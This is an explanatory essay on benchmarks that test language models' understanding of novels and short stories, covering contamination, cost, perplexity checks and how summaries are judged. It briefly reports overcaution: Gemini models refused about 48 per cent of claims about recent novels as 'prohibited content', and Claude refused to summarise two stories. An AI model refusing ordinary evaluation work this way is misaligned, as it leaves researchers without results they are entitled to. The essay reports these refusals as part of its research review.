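Memory is likely to be less useful here than on NarrativeQA. A model can learn from a study guide to *The Great Gatsby* who was driving the car that killed Myrtle Wilson, but when a reader writes a false claim by altering one small detail, that detail will often be one that no guide mentions. Both versions of the claim would then be consistent with a vague memory of the plot.

Memory can mislead people too. One of the disputed labels in the human check concerned *The Great Gatsby*. The original annotator had confused the book with a film of it. None of the recent novels had a film version that could cause this kind of mistake.

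Pham and colleagues applied the paired design to old fiction on a larger scale. They took 479 public-domain books from Project Gutenberg, including *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*, and had language models summarise each book and outline its chapters. Claude then wrote true and false claims from these. Llama 3.1 8B scored 27.9 per cent on the test pairs, barely better than guessing, and Qwen 2.5 7B scored 51.0 per cent. They report that possible exposure to the books in training did not affect these scores. That is encouraging for the continued use of free books, but large models memorise far more than small ones, so their scores might still be affected.

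These claims cost about 5 cents each, compared with $1.70 for NoCha's, but they were easier. After training on thousands of such claims about other books, Llama 3.1 8B reached 76.0 per cent on the Gutenberg pairs but only 32.2 per cent on NoCha, where it had scored 16.5 per cent before. Pham and colleagues think this is because people write about small details that a model's outline leaves out.

### The price of using recent books

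The recent novels will stay in copyright for decades, so the NoCha team had to buy them and cannot share them. The team also keeps its claims about these novels private so that developers cannot train on those claims. The public sample covers only the classics, which are the part of the benchmark least protected against contamination.

Outsiders therefore depend on the team to run the full test. On the leaderboard page, *A Novel Challenge for long-context language models*, the team invites developers to get in touch if they want their model listed, and welcomes credits to pay for the computing. Pham and colleagues thank Karpinska for running their models, even though Mohit Iyyer, a member of their group, had helped create NoCha. With QuALITY and NovelQA, by contrast, researchers can run a model themselves and submit only its answers.

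Running the test is expensive because the model must process the whole book again for every claim. The team estimated the cost for Claude 3 Opus at $3,350, slightly more than it had spent on creating the pairs. Models with smaller context windows can be tested only on the shorter books. *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (2025), a study of models stored at lower numerical precision, used only the 723 pairs whose books fitted into 128,000 tokens.

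Recent books also trigger the copyright guardrails that Hicke and colleagues avoided by choosing old ones. The two Gemini models refused to answer in about 48 per cent of cases, reporting "prohibited content", which is the main reason the six commercial models had so few pairs in common.

Testing a company's model means sharing part of a private test set with that company. To test GPT-4o, the researchers had to send OpenAI the text of each book and both claims in each pair, though not the labels. Anyone who saw a pair would know that exactly one claim was true, and could use the novel to work out which. Keeping the set off the web still prevents the most common kind of leak, in which a developer collects the answers by accident.

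Recent novels also become less reliable as a safeguard against contamination as newer models are trained. The team thought that books from 2023 might already have been in the training data of the models it tested in mid-2024, while those from 2024 probably were not. A model trained in 2026 could have learned about all of them from reviews, fan sites and pirated copies. Rebecca Yarros's *Fourth Wing*, a hugely popular 2023 fantasy novel, is a poor test of such a model because, as with *Great Expectations*, the model may already know the story.

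Avoiding contamination therefore means replacing the books. In November 2024, the team added 164 pairs from 13 more books. At the original rates, this would have taken about $550 and 50 hours of the researchers' time, so updates are practical if someone keeps doing them. But new pairs may be harder or easier than old ones, so a rise in the top score between two years could reflect better models, different books or both. When testing models on the new pairs, the team also left out those that had done no better than guessing and older versions from the same family.

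### Unpublished stories, judged by their authors

An unpublished story protects against contamination better than a recent novel, since there are no copies or reviews for a developer to collect. For *Reading Subtext*, Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues (2024) recruited nine writers willing to share such stories. Eight had a writing degree and seven had published other work. They contributed 25 stories, at most five each. The stories averaged about 4,300 tokens, and none exceeded 9,900.

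GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 70B each summarised the stories, except for two that Claude refused because of their content. The writers then rated the summaries of their own work from 1 to 4 on four questions:

- Does the summary cover the important events?
- Does it misrepresent or invent anything?
- Is it readable?
- Does it correctly explain any of the story's themes?

Asking a story's author to judge avoids paying someone else to read it closely, and the author is the person most likely to notice a small distortion. But the author also knows what they meant to convey, which may not be clear on the page. With only one judge per story, there is no way to tell whether a model missed a theme or the story left it obscure.

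To check that the stories were new to the models, the researchers measured perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts a text. If *q*₁ to *q*ₙ are the probabilities that the model gives to each of the *n* actual tokens, then:

perplexity = 1 / (*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

A perplexity of 1 means perfect prediction. Llama 2 7B scored 1.3 on the first chapter of *Pride and Prejudice*, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.77 per token. On the unpublished stories it scored between 9.2 and 21.6, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.11 to 0.05.

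The comparison shows that the model had not memorised the stories as it had memorised Jane Austen. The stories could still have been in the training data, because a single copy of a text often leaves almost no trace, as the *Hubble* experiment found. The writers' statement that they had never put the stories online is better evidence that the training data did not include them.

All three models made factual mistakes about the story in more than half of their summaries. GPT-4 and Claude produced excellent summaries about half the time, but the models had trouble with unreliable narrators and implied meanings. Subbiah and colleagues also found that ratings by language models did not match the writers' ratings well. These results are for models from winter 2023–24, and newer ones would probably make fewer mistakes.

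The stories are hard to reuse safely. The researchers had to send them to the companies that ran the models, so they warned the writers of the risk and asked the companies not to train on the stories or store them for long. Each further test would again rely on the companies to honour that request.

### Little-read stories from Reddit

Some of the same researchers also tried stories that were public but obscure. *STORYSUMM* (Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues, 2024) uses 32 stories, averaging 767 words, from two Reddit forums where amateurs post short fiction. The researchers reasoned that few people had read the stories and nobody was likely to have summarised them elsewhere. This makes commentary contamination improbable, but the stories themselves were on the open web and may well have been in training data.

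STORYSUMM tests methods of checking summaries rather than the models that write them. Three models summarised each story, giving 96 summaries, and people looked for statements that the story did not support. In one story, a traveller receives three silver coins for a gold one, but the summary mentions 15. In another, the narrator hears the voice of a dead mother who had been cruel, but all three models described the conversation as affectionate or comforting.

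People disagreed widely about how many summaries were accurate. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk accepted 97 per cent of them, freelancers from another site accepted 64 per cent, and the researchers accepted 45 per cent. Three freelancers then checked the summaries sentence by sentence and accepted 63.5 per cent. They agreed almost perfectly, but other methods of checking found real errors that all three had missed.

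Automatic checks did no better. None exceeded 70 per cent balanced accuracy, the average of a method's success rates on accurate and inaccurate summaries. Guessing would score 50 per cent. The best method missed almost half of the errors that the freelancers had found hard to spot.

These difficulties arose with stories that take a few minutes to read, so a summary of a whole novel must be much harder to check. Using unfamiliar fiction removes a source of false credit but doesn't make summaries easier to check. NoCha largely avoids this problem by having models judge only whether a claim is true.

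### What short stories leave out

The 25 stories in *Reading Subtext* together contain about 108,000 tokens, fewer than the average book in NoCha. STORYSUMM's 32 stories together are about half as long as *The Great Gatsby*. Samples this small can reveal common kinds of error, but a few unusual stories could easily change which model scores highest.

Fiction.liveBench instead varies the length of each story. It has 36 questions about 30 stories and uses several versions of each, from the original to one that keeps little more than the key details. Comparing a model's scores across the versions shows how much the extra text lowers its score. Epoch AI, a research group, republishes the results.

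An experiment with NoCha suggests that this effect can be large. The benchmark includes four collections of short pieces, and models received either the whole collection or only the piece that a claim concerned. Claude 3 Opus judged 26 of 69 pairs correctly with the whole collection and 44 with the single piece, while Gemini 1.5 Pro scored about the same either way. For some models, then, a good result on a 4,000-token story is weak evidence of how well they would handle the same story inside a book.
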